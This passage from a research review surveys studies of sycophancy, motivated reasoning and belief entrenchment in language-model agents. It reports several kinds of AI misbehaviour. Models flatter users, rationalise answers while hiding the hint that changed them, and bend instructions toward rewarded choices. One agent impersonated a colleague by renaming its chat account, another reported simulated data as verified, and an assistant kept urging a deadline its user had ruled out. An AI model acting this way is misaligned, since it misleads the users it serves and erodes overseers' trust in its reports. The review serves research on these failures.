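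Reasoning protects models less when the earlier mistake is a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models an incorrect solution, told them to check it, and asked them to solve the problem themselves. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models started without the incorrect solution. On one set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 59% to 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 91% to 85% for GPT-5, and stayed at 99% for Gemini 3 Pro.

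Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested did worse with a wrong solution in the prompt, even when the prompt stated that it was wrong. In a puzzle that asks the player to make 24 from four numbers, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions they wrote from scratch. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the solution to be wrong, it was still much less accurate than when it started from scratch, while two Nemotron models largely recovered in such cases.

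An agent can therefore reject a conclusion and still follow the reasoning that led to it. If the checkout agent crossed out "database fault" but left the line in its notes, it might then suspect the database's network connection. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, but rose when it solved each problem several times independently and chose the most common answer.

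## Experiments on sycophancy and motivated reasoning in models

The agent that wrote 14 diagnoses about a tomato had nothing to gain from its mistake, and ordinary failures of reading and memory can explain it. Motivated reasoning also requires a motive to favour a conclusion whether or not it is true. Researchers have looked for this in language models by offering them outcomes they seem to prefer, by repeating experiments first run on people, and by rewarding particular answers. In everyday systems, the most likely source of the motive is training that rewards agreement with the user.

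### Preferences that do not act as incentives

Smolin and Wilder (2026) conclude in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that describing highly capable models as holding beliefs is useful because an inferred belief helps predict their output. The evidence that models have desires is weaker.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the others. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Judges who did not know about the promise preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt simply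 urged the model to do its best, the judges preferred the resulting work 77% of the time.

The models could therefore do better work, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred did not lead them to do it. Their work did get worse when winning would fund a harmful cause that developers had probably trained them to avoid. Judges preferred that work to work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time, which may reflect a mild form of refusal. The experiment measured only the quality of the work, so it can't rule out that a preference slants a model's conclusions.

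### Repeating studies of political reasoning

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. It calls these "base" models, meaning that the prompt gave them no persona.

In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law and learned which party supported it. The experimenters told some people they would have to justify their choice of party, to make party loyalty more prominent, and told others they would have to justify their opinion of the law, to encourage accuracy. The first instruction moved people towards their party's position, but the second had no effect. Another study presented politicized claims about fracking or carbon nanotubes, sometimes with a warning or correction. The other two studies varied how divided the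 parties were on issues such as oil drilling and tax cuts, and one also varied how much the issue affected the reader.

The models did not respond to these changes as people had. For each study, Pate and colleagues compared how the conditions ranked by the models' responses and by people's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy study, and 19 of the 22 correlations were below 0.32. In the study of oil drilling and immigration, the models' opinions moved in the same direction as people's, or stayed unchanged when people's did, in only 17% to 54% of conditions.

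People's opinions also matched their ratings of the arguments more closely than the models' opinions did. The correlation was 0.79 and 0.90 for people in the two studies that measured it, but 0.67 and 0.66 for o3-mini, the most consistent model across both. Many models often declined to give an opinion, and only three of the ten answered often enough to include in all four studies.

These results are a good reason not to use such models in place of survey respondents, but they are weaker evidence about whether models have motives. A prompt can't strengthen party loyalty in a model that has none. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats because models tend to lean left, but a model can hold left-leaning opinions without wanting to agree with Democratic leaders. In the study of fracking and nanotubes, they did give some models demographic profiles, and these models still did not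 behave like people.

### Personas and rewards

Models take a political side when a prompt assigns them one. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged messages as a neutral social media user or as one with left- or right-leaning views. In the neutral role, they generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. Partisan personas made endorsements more polarized, especially for messages that used these techniques. This looks like motivated reasoning, but a model without political motives could give the same answers by predicting what a partisan would say.

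Rewards come closer to creating a motive. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to recommend either the safer or the riskier of two options, then instructed each copy to do the opposite. As training went on, the copies followed the instruction less often and increasingly reinterpreted it to justify the rewarded choice. Copies trained with different rewards therefore reached and justified opposite conclusions on similar questions. This is one of the stronger signs of motivated reasoning, though the study used only one model and ran each experiment once.

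Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, describe a related pattern in several families of models. When a multiple-choice question includes a hint, a model may switch to the suggested answer and write reasoning that supports it without mentioning the hint. Following a hint can be sensible, since hints are often right, but the written reasoning then omits what changed the answer.

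### How training can reward agreement

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the answer that agrees with them in 55% of pairs that are otherwise equally good. In a standard version of the method, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by the log-odds of that choice, ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Fully optimized training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

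e^(0.20/β),

where β limits how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time will agree 88% of the time.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that models often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, list human feedback as one of several possible causes of sycophancy. Even without a reward for agreement, a model may take a user's hypothesis as a request to find support for it, or continue the conversation in whatever way best fits what the user has said.

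### Separating sycophancy from trust

A user's opinion is also evidence, so a reasonable model should give it some weight. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate this reasonable weighting from sycophancy. They give a model some evidence and ask for a probability, such as the chance that a conversation will end in a certain way. They ask again, adding that another person, identified only by a first name, believes it will. The third time, they present the belief as the user's own, with the words "I believe". The table shows how far each opinion moved the model's answers, in log-odds.

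| Model | Shift towards another person's opinion | Further shift if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Phi-4 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |

A further shift of 0.069 would move a model from 50% to about 52%, and one of 1.163 would move it to 76%. GPT-4o mini changed its answer mostly because someone held the opinion, whoever it was, while the two Llama models changed theirs only when the user held it. Giving the user's opinion some extra weight could be reasonable, because a user may know more about the situation than a stranger.

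Atwell and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to calculate what each answer should have been, based on the model's own estimates of how likely the evidence was. The user's opinion increased the error when the model had already moved too far, and generally reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. The increase follows from arithmetic, because in the cases they considered, the opinion raised an estimate that was already too high. The Bayesian answer gives the opinion no weight, so this measure counts even reasonable trust in the user as an error.

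Training Llama 3.2 1B on its most Bayesian answers reduced the extra shift towards the user from 1.163 to 0.120. But its shift towards other people's opinions rose from almost nothing to 0.657, so the model had mostly learned to treat both sources alike.

Another sign of motivated reasoning in people is that knowing which answer is desirable affects them more if they learn it before they see the evidence than after. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, cite a similar result from Aaron Fanous and colleagues, who found that models agreed with users more often when the user's view came with the question than when it followed the model's first answer. However, in the second case the model can see its first answer, and Kumaran and colleagues found that this alone makes a model less likely to switch.

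None of these experiments tests whether a model will search for support for an answer it has an incentive to reach but does not expect to be true, or whether it will give up part of a reward to avoid useful evidence. The searches in Xiao and Yu's study don't test this either, because the user had asked the agents to check the suggested answer.

### Long conversations and user profiles

Most tests of sycophancy use a single short exchange. Jain and colleagues instead had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models either these conversations or a short profile of the user, and asked for advice on posts from an online forum. In these posts, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers counted how often the models found no fault with the person asking.

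The profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT-4.1 Mini 16%. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations but did not change significantly with the profile, and GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. Artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable, which a wish to please a particular person would not explain. Jain suggests in Zewe's article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

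For political explanations, the content of the conversation did matter. Participants found that a model's answers reflected their views more closely only when the model could work out those views from the conversation.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that one general tendency to please users explains these results. The researchers tested 13 models on 450 political dilemmas. Some models moved readily towards a user's stated opinion but not towards views associated with the user's demographic group, while others did the reverse. A persona changed a model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user then moved it.

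### When the user's belief becomes the agent's

Sycophancy may entrench a false belief when an agent gives up its own view too easily and then holds on to the user's. Suppose the checkout agent has read the payment log and correctly blames the payment module, but the developer insists that the database is at fault. The agent gives in and writes "database fault" in its notes. A week later, it again investigates the database first, even if the developer no longer believes the database is at fault.

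*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two agent frameworks. In one task, a user insists that people should catalogue and store all their belongings and never throw any away. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients. The agent can't see the first conversation, but it can read any notes it made. One agent had recorded the method as the user's preference, and its guide told clients to catalogue every item.

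Agents relied on the user's claim in 68% of runs when they had saved it and 36% when they had not. The agents chose what to save, so part of this gap could arise because a model that found a claim convincing was more likely both to save it and to repeat it later. Between runs of the same task, the gap was still 28 points. In 39% of all runs, the agent's note presented the claim with more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a fact. Some claims were preferences or debatable opinions, though, so relying on one did not always mean holding a false belief.

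Newer models relied on the claims much less often. In one framework, GPT-6 Sol did so in 15% of runs, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. But across the newest models from four developers, the rate was still 41% with a saved claim and 17% without one.

Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. When the user took back the claim in conversation, the agent's reliance on it in the same subject area fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% in one framework. An agent that held these beliefs only to please the user should have dropped them then. When the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, the rate fell to 30.3%, but about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterward, so the improvement can't have come mainly from deletion. Telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified reduced the rate further, to 27.8%.

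*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) includes questions with clear factual answers. For example, an agent might remember the user saying that, according to their school, the Great Wall is visible from space with the naked eye. The user later asks neutrally whether this is true. On these factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56% to 63% of the time with seven memory systems.

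In other tasks, a user's remembered preference conflicted with evidence elsewhere in the conversation. The reason the model, Qwen3-8B, made errors depended on which memory system supplied its information. With A-Mem, it always received both the preference and the evidence but answered correctly only 26% of the time, so its errors came from failing to use the evidence. With LightMem, it received only the preference in 89% of cases and got all of those wrong because it lacked the evidence.

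Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?" lowered its average accuracy by 10 to 28 points across four set-ups. Xiang and colleagues think the question reinforced answers based on misleading memories. The model could also have abandoned correct answers, as models do in ordinary tests of sycophancy, and the drop in accuracy is consistent with either explanation. Telling the model to use memory cautiously raised accuracy by 32 points on tasks where memory conflicted with evidence and the model could see the whole conversation. But it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used what it remembered.

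### When the user becomes more certain too

An agreeable chatbot can also strengthen a user's false belief, which the user may then repeat to the chatbot with more confidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who follows Bayes' rule in a 100-round conversation. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the more confident they are in an opinion, the more likely they are to state it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which supports the truth with probability 0.6, and reports one. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated.

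If the chatbot always does this and may invent evidence, half of users become at least 99% confident in the false answer. Restricting it to true evidence reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it. When the user states the false answer, the chance that at least one of the two pieces supports it is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

The user therefore sees support for the false answer 64% of the time, compared with 40% if the chatbot chose at random. Because the user assumes that it does choose at random, they become more confident in the false answer. Users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic are harder to mislead. A chatbot restricted to the truth does more harm to these users than one that invents evidence, perhaps because they find selective reporting harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily, so the model shows how such spirals can happen but not how common they are.

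Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's task in which the rule was "all even numbers". After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed another set of numbers that fit the rule. Of the people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and their average confidence fell by 57 points over three rounds. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% found it, and average confidence rose by 5 points. The results were about the same when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses.

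Their mathematical analysis shows why a test based on average beliefs could miss this problem. Suppose many users are 60% confident in A and 40% confident in B, and each tells the chatbot one of the two answers with those probabilities. The chatbot then produces examples as if the stated answer were true. The examples raise some users' confidence in A and others' confidence in B. These changes cancel out on average, so the users' beliefs satisfy the martingale property. But over many rounds, each user becomes more certain of one answer, until about 60% are convinced of A and 40% of B, regardless of which is true.

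## Records of agents that had contrary evidence and did not use it

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which evidence an agent could see. Other researchers have read the trajectories of agents doing longer tasks to find where a belief went wrong and whether anything the agent saw should have corrected it. Three studies from 2026 report that agents often had contrary evidence and did not use it, but their figures depend heavily on which runs the researchers read and what they counted as evidence.

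### Results that led to no conclusion

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some domains mostly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts, while others required it to investigate, for example by identifying the ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now more than a year old.

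Ríos-García and colleagues took a sample of the trajectories and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, turn each into a diagram. The model labelled messages as hypotheses, tests, evidence or judgements, and added arrows to show which messages drew on which. In 68% of trajectories, the agent collected evidence that had no arrow to any later judgement or hypothesis, which the researchers count as ignoring evidence. In 26%, the agent revised a hypothesis because of evidence against it.

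In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and suspected an isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. Simulation errors can misplace a signal, but they don't change the number of hydrogen atoms, which follows from the compound's structure.

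The 68% includes much weaker cases than this one. The annotating model had instructions to label every tool result as evidence, so a list of files would count as ignored even if the agent had no reason to mention it again. That may be why the rate was higher for routine procedures (82%) than for investigations (60%). Longer runs are also more likely to include an unused result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and tended to use its tools most, yet it ignored evidence in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

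The annotating model could also have missed some links, such as a conclusion that drew on a much earlier result, because it read only 20 messages at a time and was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. Experts reviewed 25 of the diagrams and agreed with about 96% of the labels and arrows, but missing arrows are harder to notice than wrong ones.

The 26% is hard to interpret because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. A better guide to entrenchment is how often an agent met a contradiction and neither revised its hypothesis nor proposed another. This happened in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Revisions prompted by contrary evidence occurred in 41%, 21% and 13%. (The paper's appendix elsewhere gives revision rates of only 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, which do not fit the overall figure of 26%.)

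Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they continued from part of an earlier run. In the investigations, inheriting the first one or two steps of a successful run made little difference. When agents inherited nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less on the spectra and ion tasks but stayed at 40% or more on a machine-learning task. Agents may struggle to abandon a wrong line of reasoning they inherit. But the software also repeated the failed run's actions, which used up resources such as the limited sample in the ion task, so some of these agents may have been unable to recover.

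### Waiting for a reply from the wrong person

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent, which had administrator access to the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited. It reported that it was still waiting for a reply for the remaining 81 turns, and the run ended with nothing downloaded.

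The agent falsely believed that it had asked Alex. Two of the results it received showed that it had not, and the continuing silence was a further sign. The agent could have found the mistake without a wider search. The record doesn't show why it didn't. The agent may have considered the evidence and kept its belief, or it may just have repeated its previous message each turn without considering anything.

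Wang and colleagues then examined 95 failed runs from other systems, in which several agents work together, mostly to answer questions. A Claude model read each run in full, identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure, and looked for evidence against it. This mistake typically came within the first fifth of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), contrary evidence appeared in the record before the failure, and in 32 of these it was already there when the agent made the mistake.

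Agents acted on the contrary evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. For example, one agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents tried to recover in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these attempts fully removed the mistaken information, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but not the belief behind the problem, so the agent returned to the same loop in a different form.

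### What a sample of failures leaves out

These figures don't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. Agents that notice a mistake often correct it and succeed, and a study of failures leaves those runs out.

Suppose 100 runs each contain an early mistake and later evidence against it. Agents act on the evidence in 60 runs, and 54 of these succeed. In the other 40, agents ignore the evidence and fail. A researcher who reads only the 46 failures will find that agents ignored the evidence in 40 of them, or 87%. That is close to the 88% that Wang and colleagues report, but in this example agents ignored the evidence in only 40% of all runs.

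The finding that no attempt at recovery fully worked is even less informative, because the researchers recorded the earliest mistake in each run that contributed to the failure. This excludes any mistake that the agents had already fixed. In 11 runs, the recorded mistake came later than the one human annotators had previously marked as decisive, and in most of those runs the agents had fixed the earlier mistake.

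Some agents also had no chance to use the evidence later. In 16 of the 29 runs by a system called Magentic-One, the experiment's software produced the final answer, usually because a content filter had stopped the agent in charge. Wang and colleagues did not have a person check how the Claude model classified evidence as used or unused.

Researchers need successful runs as well as failed ones to estimate how often agents correct themselves, and *Failure as a Process* includes 610 successful runs. People made the final decision on every label. Half of the failed runs contained their decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the annotators saw no successful recovery, and by about step 16, half had shown some outward sign of the error.

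In many of these runs, the agent probably worked for several steps before any external sign of its mistake appeared. This fits a lack of contrary evidence better than a failure to use it. But the agents did not recover after the sign appeared, and the files could have contained evidence against their assumptions before any command failed.

Wang and colleagues also had the model assess which safeguards would have caught each mistake. By its assessment, an independent judge that read the unused evidence would have caught the mistake in 70 of the 95 runs, and a rule to check beliefs against the environment before acting on them would have caught it in 41. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35, because in most of the other runs the mistake was in the plan or the instructions and the agent would have repeated it. The researchers did not rerun any agents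 with these safeguards.

### Working out what a hypothesis predicts

Evidence that looks decisive to someone who knows the answer may not have looked decisive to the agent. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, studied this problem with 60 simulated organisms whose workings they knew exactly. Each organism has 20 genes, three external signals, three measurable traits and one fault, which is either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal stuck on. The agent can't see how the genes affect one another. It can run up to 31 experiments, raising, lowering or blocking genes and turning on signals to see how the traits respond. It then names the fault before testing a treatment.

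Agents were better at treating the organisms than at diagnosing them. On the 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored healthy traits every time but scored only 55% on diagnosis. Changing one gene can make up for a fault in another, so a successful treatment does not prove the diagnosis. The checkout agent made a similar mistake when it took it as proof of a database fault that the timeouts had stopped.

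Because Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault, they could identify experiments that would distinguish the true fault from others that fit the initial readings. Such experiments existed for 43 organisms. Agents chose them 24% of the time, only slightly more often than the 19% expected from random choice. In 91% of sessions, agents ran at least one before their diagnosis, and typically ran 16 more experiments afterwards. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

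Limited search still caused some of the failures. In 108 of the 420 sessions, the agent never experimented on the faulty gene or signal, and it did not name the right fault in any of those 108. GPT-4o accounted for 43 of these sessions and Opus 4.6 for three. When agents pushed the faulty component both up and down, they were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% when they pushed it in only one direction. But an agent that already suspects the right component is more likely to test it thoroughly, so the thorough testing may not have caused the success.

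To find out why agents failed after seeing useful evidence, Gogleva and colleagues asked the seven models about completed experiments. In the simplest questions, a model saw two possible faults, the reading each one predicted, and the actual reading. Six models always chose the right fault, and DeepSeek V3 did so 97% of the time.

The researchers then told each model that one of the two faults was its current hypothesis. When the reading contradicted that hypothesis, the models revised it in 94% to 100% of cases. They might be less likely to revise a hypothesis they had formed themselves. Their more common mistake was to treat an uninformative reading as evidence. When the two faults predicted almost the same reading, the models correctly answered in only 30% to 53% of cases that the reading did not distinguish between them.

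In the harder tests, the models read the full record of an earlier session, usually about 22 experiments long. All but one of the 43 records came from Opus 4.6. In the first version, the models also received two possible faults and the readings each fault predicted for every experiment. The second version left out the predictions, and the third left out both the predictions and the faults. The table shows how often each model was right, alongside its results from its own sessions.

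| Model | Two faults, with predictions | Two faults, no predictions | No list of faults | Own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

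The models were 88% to 100% accurate when given the predictions for each fault and 51% to 74% accurate without them. Guessing would give about 50%, since the models almost never answered that the evidence was undecided. Limited search can't explain the drop, because the models received the same experiments in both versions and had nothing to choose or fetch. They could also find the decisive result in a long record when they had the predictions, so the errors came from having to work out the predictions themselves.

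Without those predictions, an agent can't estimate a likelihood ratio. Suppose that blocking a gene lowers a trait to 0.5. If the expected value is 0.8 under the agent's favoured fault and 0.5 under another, the result is strong evidence against the favourite. An agent that can't work out either expected value won't recognise the result as contrary evidence, though someone reading its trajectory might think it ignored the result to protect its belief.

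However, the researchers used their full knowledge of the organism to make the predictions in the first version. A record of 22 experiments may not show enough about how the genes are connected for anyone to make the same predictions, so some of the drop could reflect missing information. The models also had to answer within 1,024 tokens, which left little room to work through so many experiments. Qwen 3.5 was right 77% of the time with no list of faults but only 53% when it had to choose between two, which should be easier. The test with two faults may therefore understate what some models can infer.

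The last two columns suggest that weaker models also gathered poorer evidence. GPT-4o was right 9% of the time in its own sessions, but 37% of the time when it read records almost entirely from Opus 4.6.

In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each time, the reading was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from a fault in G008. After 14 more experiments, the agent still named G008. None of the three results was decisive by the researchers' standard, but if each had been twice as likely under the true fault as under a fault in G008, and the results were independent, together they would have multiplied the odds in favor of the true fault over G008 by eight. After committing to its diagnosis, the agent ran a decisive experiment. The expected reading for a fault in G008 was 0.79, and the agent observed 0.60.

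### Making agents record their beliefs

An agent might make better use of its evidence if it had to write down what each result implied. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for this purpose. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and explaining the change. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. The software enforces these limits, but the agent chooses the probabilities.

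Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions in materials science, such as what determines which crystal structure a simulation favours for each compound in a family. The agent abandoned some hypotheses. One explanation that was plausible from textbooks fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and a revised version of it fell from 0.58 to 0.18. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported.

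The researchers suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. The first explanation is plausible because many of the high starting probabilities belonged to hypotheses that built on earlier ones. Hypotheses that merged earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, while entirely new ones started at 0.35.

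Still, if the starting probabilities were accurate, a few of these hypotheses should have failed. With 15 independent hypotheses that each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be

0.8¹⁵ = 3.5%.

The number 15 is only illustrative, and merged hypotheses are not independent because they share evidence. But any hypothesis that started between 0.7 and 0.8 had to rise in probability to end as supported. If that rise was predictable, the agent's beliefs violated the martingale property, and it should have started with a higher probability.

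The protocol also leaves the agent to judge its own evidence. A calculation's result can change a probability only if the agent certifies it as trustworthy, so a biased agent could keep a favoured hypothesis by refusing to certify results against it. The protocol cannot make an agent use what it finds, either. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any hypothesis.

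Takahara and Mizoguchi compared their agent with one that used the same model to make and revise plans. The planning agent recorded no changes of belief in any of its three runs, but it had no registry in which to record them, so it may have changed its mind without stating a new belief. The comparison also didn't measure whether the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

*Let It Go*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes "narrative lock-in", in which an agent mistakes a fluent, consistent explanation for established fact and then interprets later evidence on that basis. Corrections from the user often fail to dislodge the explanation. Critic programs and instructions to reflect often fail too, because they may start from the same false premise. The paper proposes checking the agent from outside with a system called Nexus. One part records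 what the agent does, another keeps a separate account of the state of the task, and a third intervenes when it finds claims that don't match the evidence.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers reproduced narrative lock-in, and Nexus helped agents recover from it. They tested four models on eight kinds of task and set out to trigger the problem, so the results don't show how often it arises in ordinary work. The definition of narrative lock-in also covers several failures. An agent may keep its explanation because it gives the contrary evidence too little weight, or because it can't tell that the evidence is contrary, like the models that could not work out what each fault predicted.

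### A case from everyday use

O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why* describes a developer who used Claude Cowork to plan work on an open-source tool and pass instructions to a second agent. The developer alone set the schedule, and had told Cowork that there was no deadline and that every outstanding fix would go into the current release, but Cowork still behaved as if time were short.

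The only person who could set a deadline had given the agent the contrary evidence in a plain statement. The agent may have concluded from something in the project that the work was urgent and then failed to revise that belief. Or it may have picked up a habit in training of urging people to release software, in which case nothing in the conversation had produced the belief. The agent's explanation can't settle which of these happened, because models sometimes leave out what influenced them, as Mirtaheri and Belkin found with hints. The full trajectory would be better evidence, since it could show whether the agent had written down a deadline and whether it returned to that note after the developer corrected it.

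## How entrenchment can be detected

A single run seldom shows whether an agent reached a false belief through bias or bad luck, even if the trajectory records every step. Researchers can look for a pattern across many questions, or rerun a task with one thing changed.

### The Martingale Score

To test whether a model's present belief predicts its next change, which would violate the martingale property, He and colleagues record the model's probability for a claim before and after it reasons. They do this for many questions and fit a straight line to the results:

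change in belief = M × starting belief + c

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For starting beliefs bᵢ and changes Δbᵢ, least squares gives

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean b)².

If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% gains 6 points more on average than one that starts at 20%. The published scores are per reasoning step, so the effect could build up over a long chain of reasoning.

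The study covered six models, all now well over a year old, and three domains. The models forecast events from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each run had either no system prompt, a "critical thinking" prompt, or a "prior-conforming" prompt that told the model to give only arguments for its existing belief. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. The table shows these scores averaged over the six models.

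| Domain | No prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, showed less entrenchment than the others, which did not differ clearly from one another. He et al. also had models debate copies of themselves and concluded that debate reduces entrenchment. Debate lowered the average score for forecasting and r/ChangeMyView, but raised it for paper acceptance from 0.057 to 0.143.

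The last column of the table tests the measure. A model that follows the prior-conforming prompt should become more entrenched, so its score should rise. The score doubled for forecasting, but for paper acceptance it fell to about zero, and three of the six models had negative scores, possibly because one-sided arguments pushed beliefs close to 0% or 100% in the first step, after which they could move only one way.

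### Two reasoners that the score misjudges

A reasoner that never changes its mind gets an M of zero, the same score as a perfect Bayesian, because every Δbᵢ is zero. A reasoner that raises every belief by five points regardless of the evidence also scores zero, because the constant c accounts for the uniform increase.

Now consider a reasoner with good but timid hunches. It gives some claims 60% and others 40%, and then looks up the answers. Of the claims it put at 60%, eight in ten turn out to be true, so its belief goes to 100% for those eight and 0% for the other two, an average of 80%. Of the claims it put at 40%, two in ten are true, and the average falls to 20%. The slope is

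M = (0.2 − (−0.2)) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 2,

which is about twenty times the typical score for r/ChangeMyView. Yet this reasoner handled its evidence perfectly, and its only fault was to start out underconfident.

Accuracy can help separate underconfidence from entrenchment. If models had merely started too close to 50%, moving further from it would have improved their forecasts. He and colleagues found the opposite in step-by-step forecasting. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.25. Set-ups with M near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with M around 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation across set-ups, so something else about a model or prompt could explain both M and accuracy, though the correlation remained when the researchers controlled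 for several such factors. They found no such link for paper acceptance, and opinions on r/ChangeMyView have no agreed answers to check against. Underconfidence therefore remains a possible explanation in these two domains, which had the higher values of M.

The study also tested only reasoning, without any search for new evidence. It can't show whether an agent's searches entrench its beliefs.

### Beliefs scored by another model

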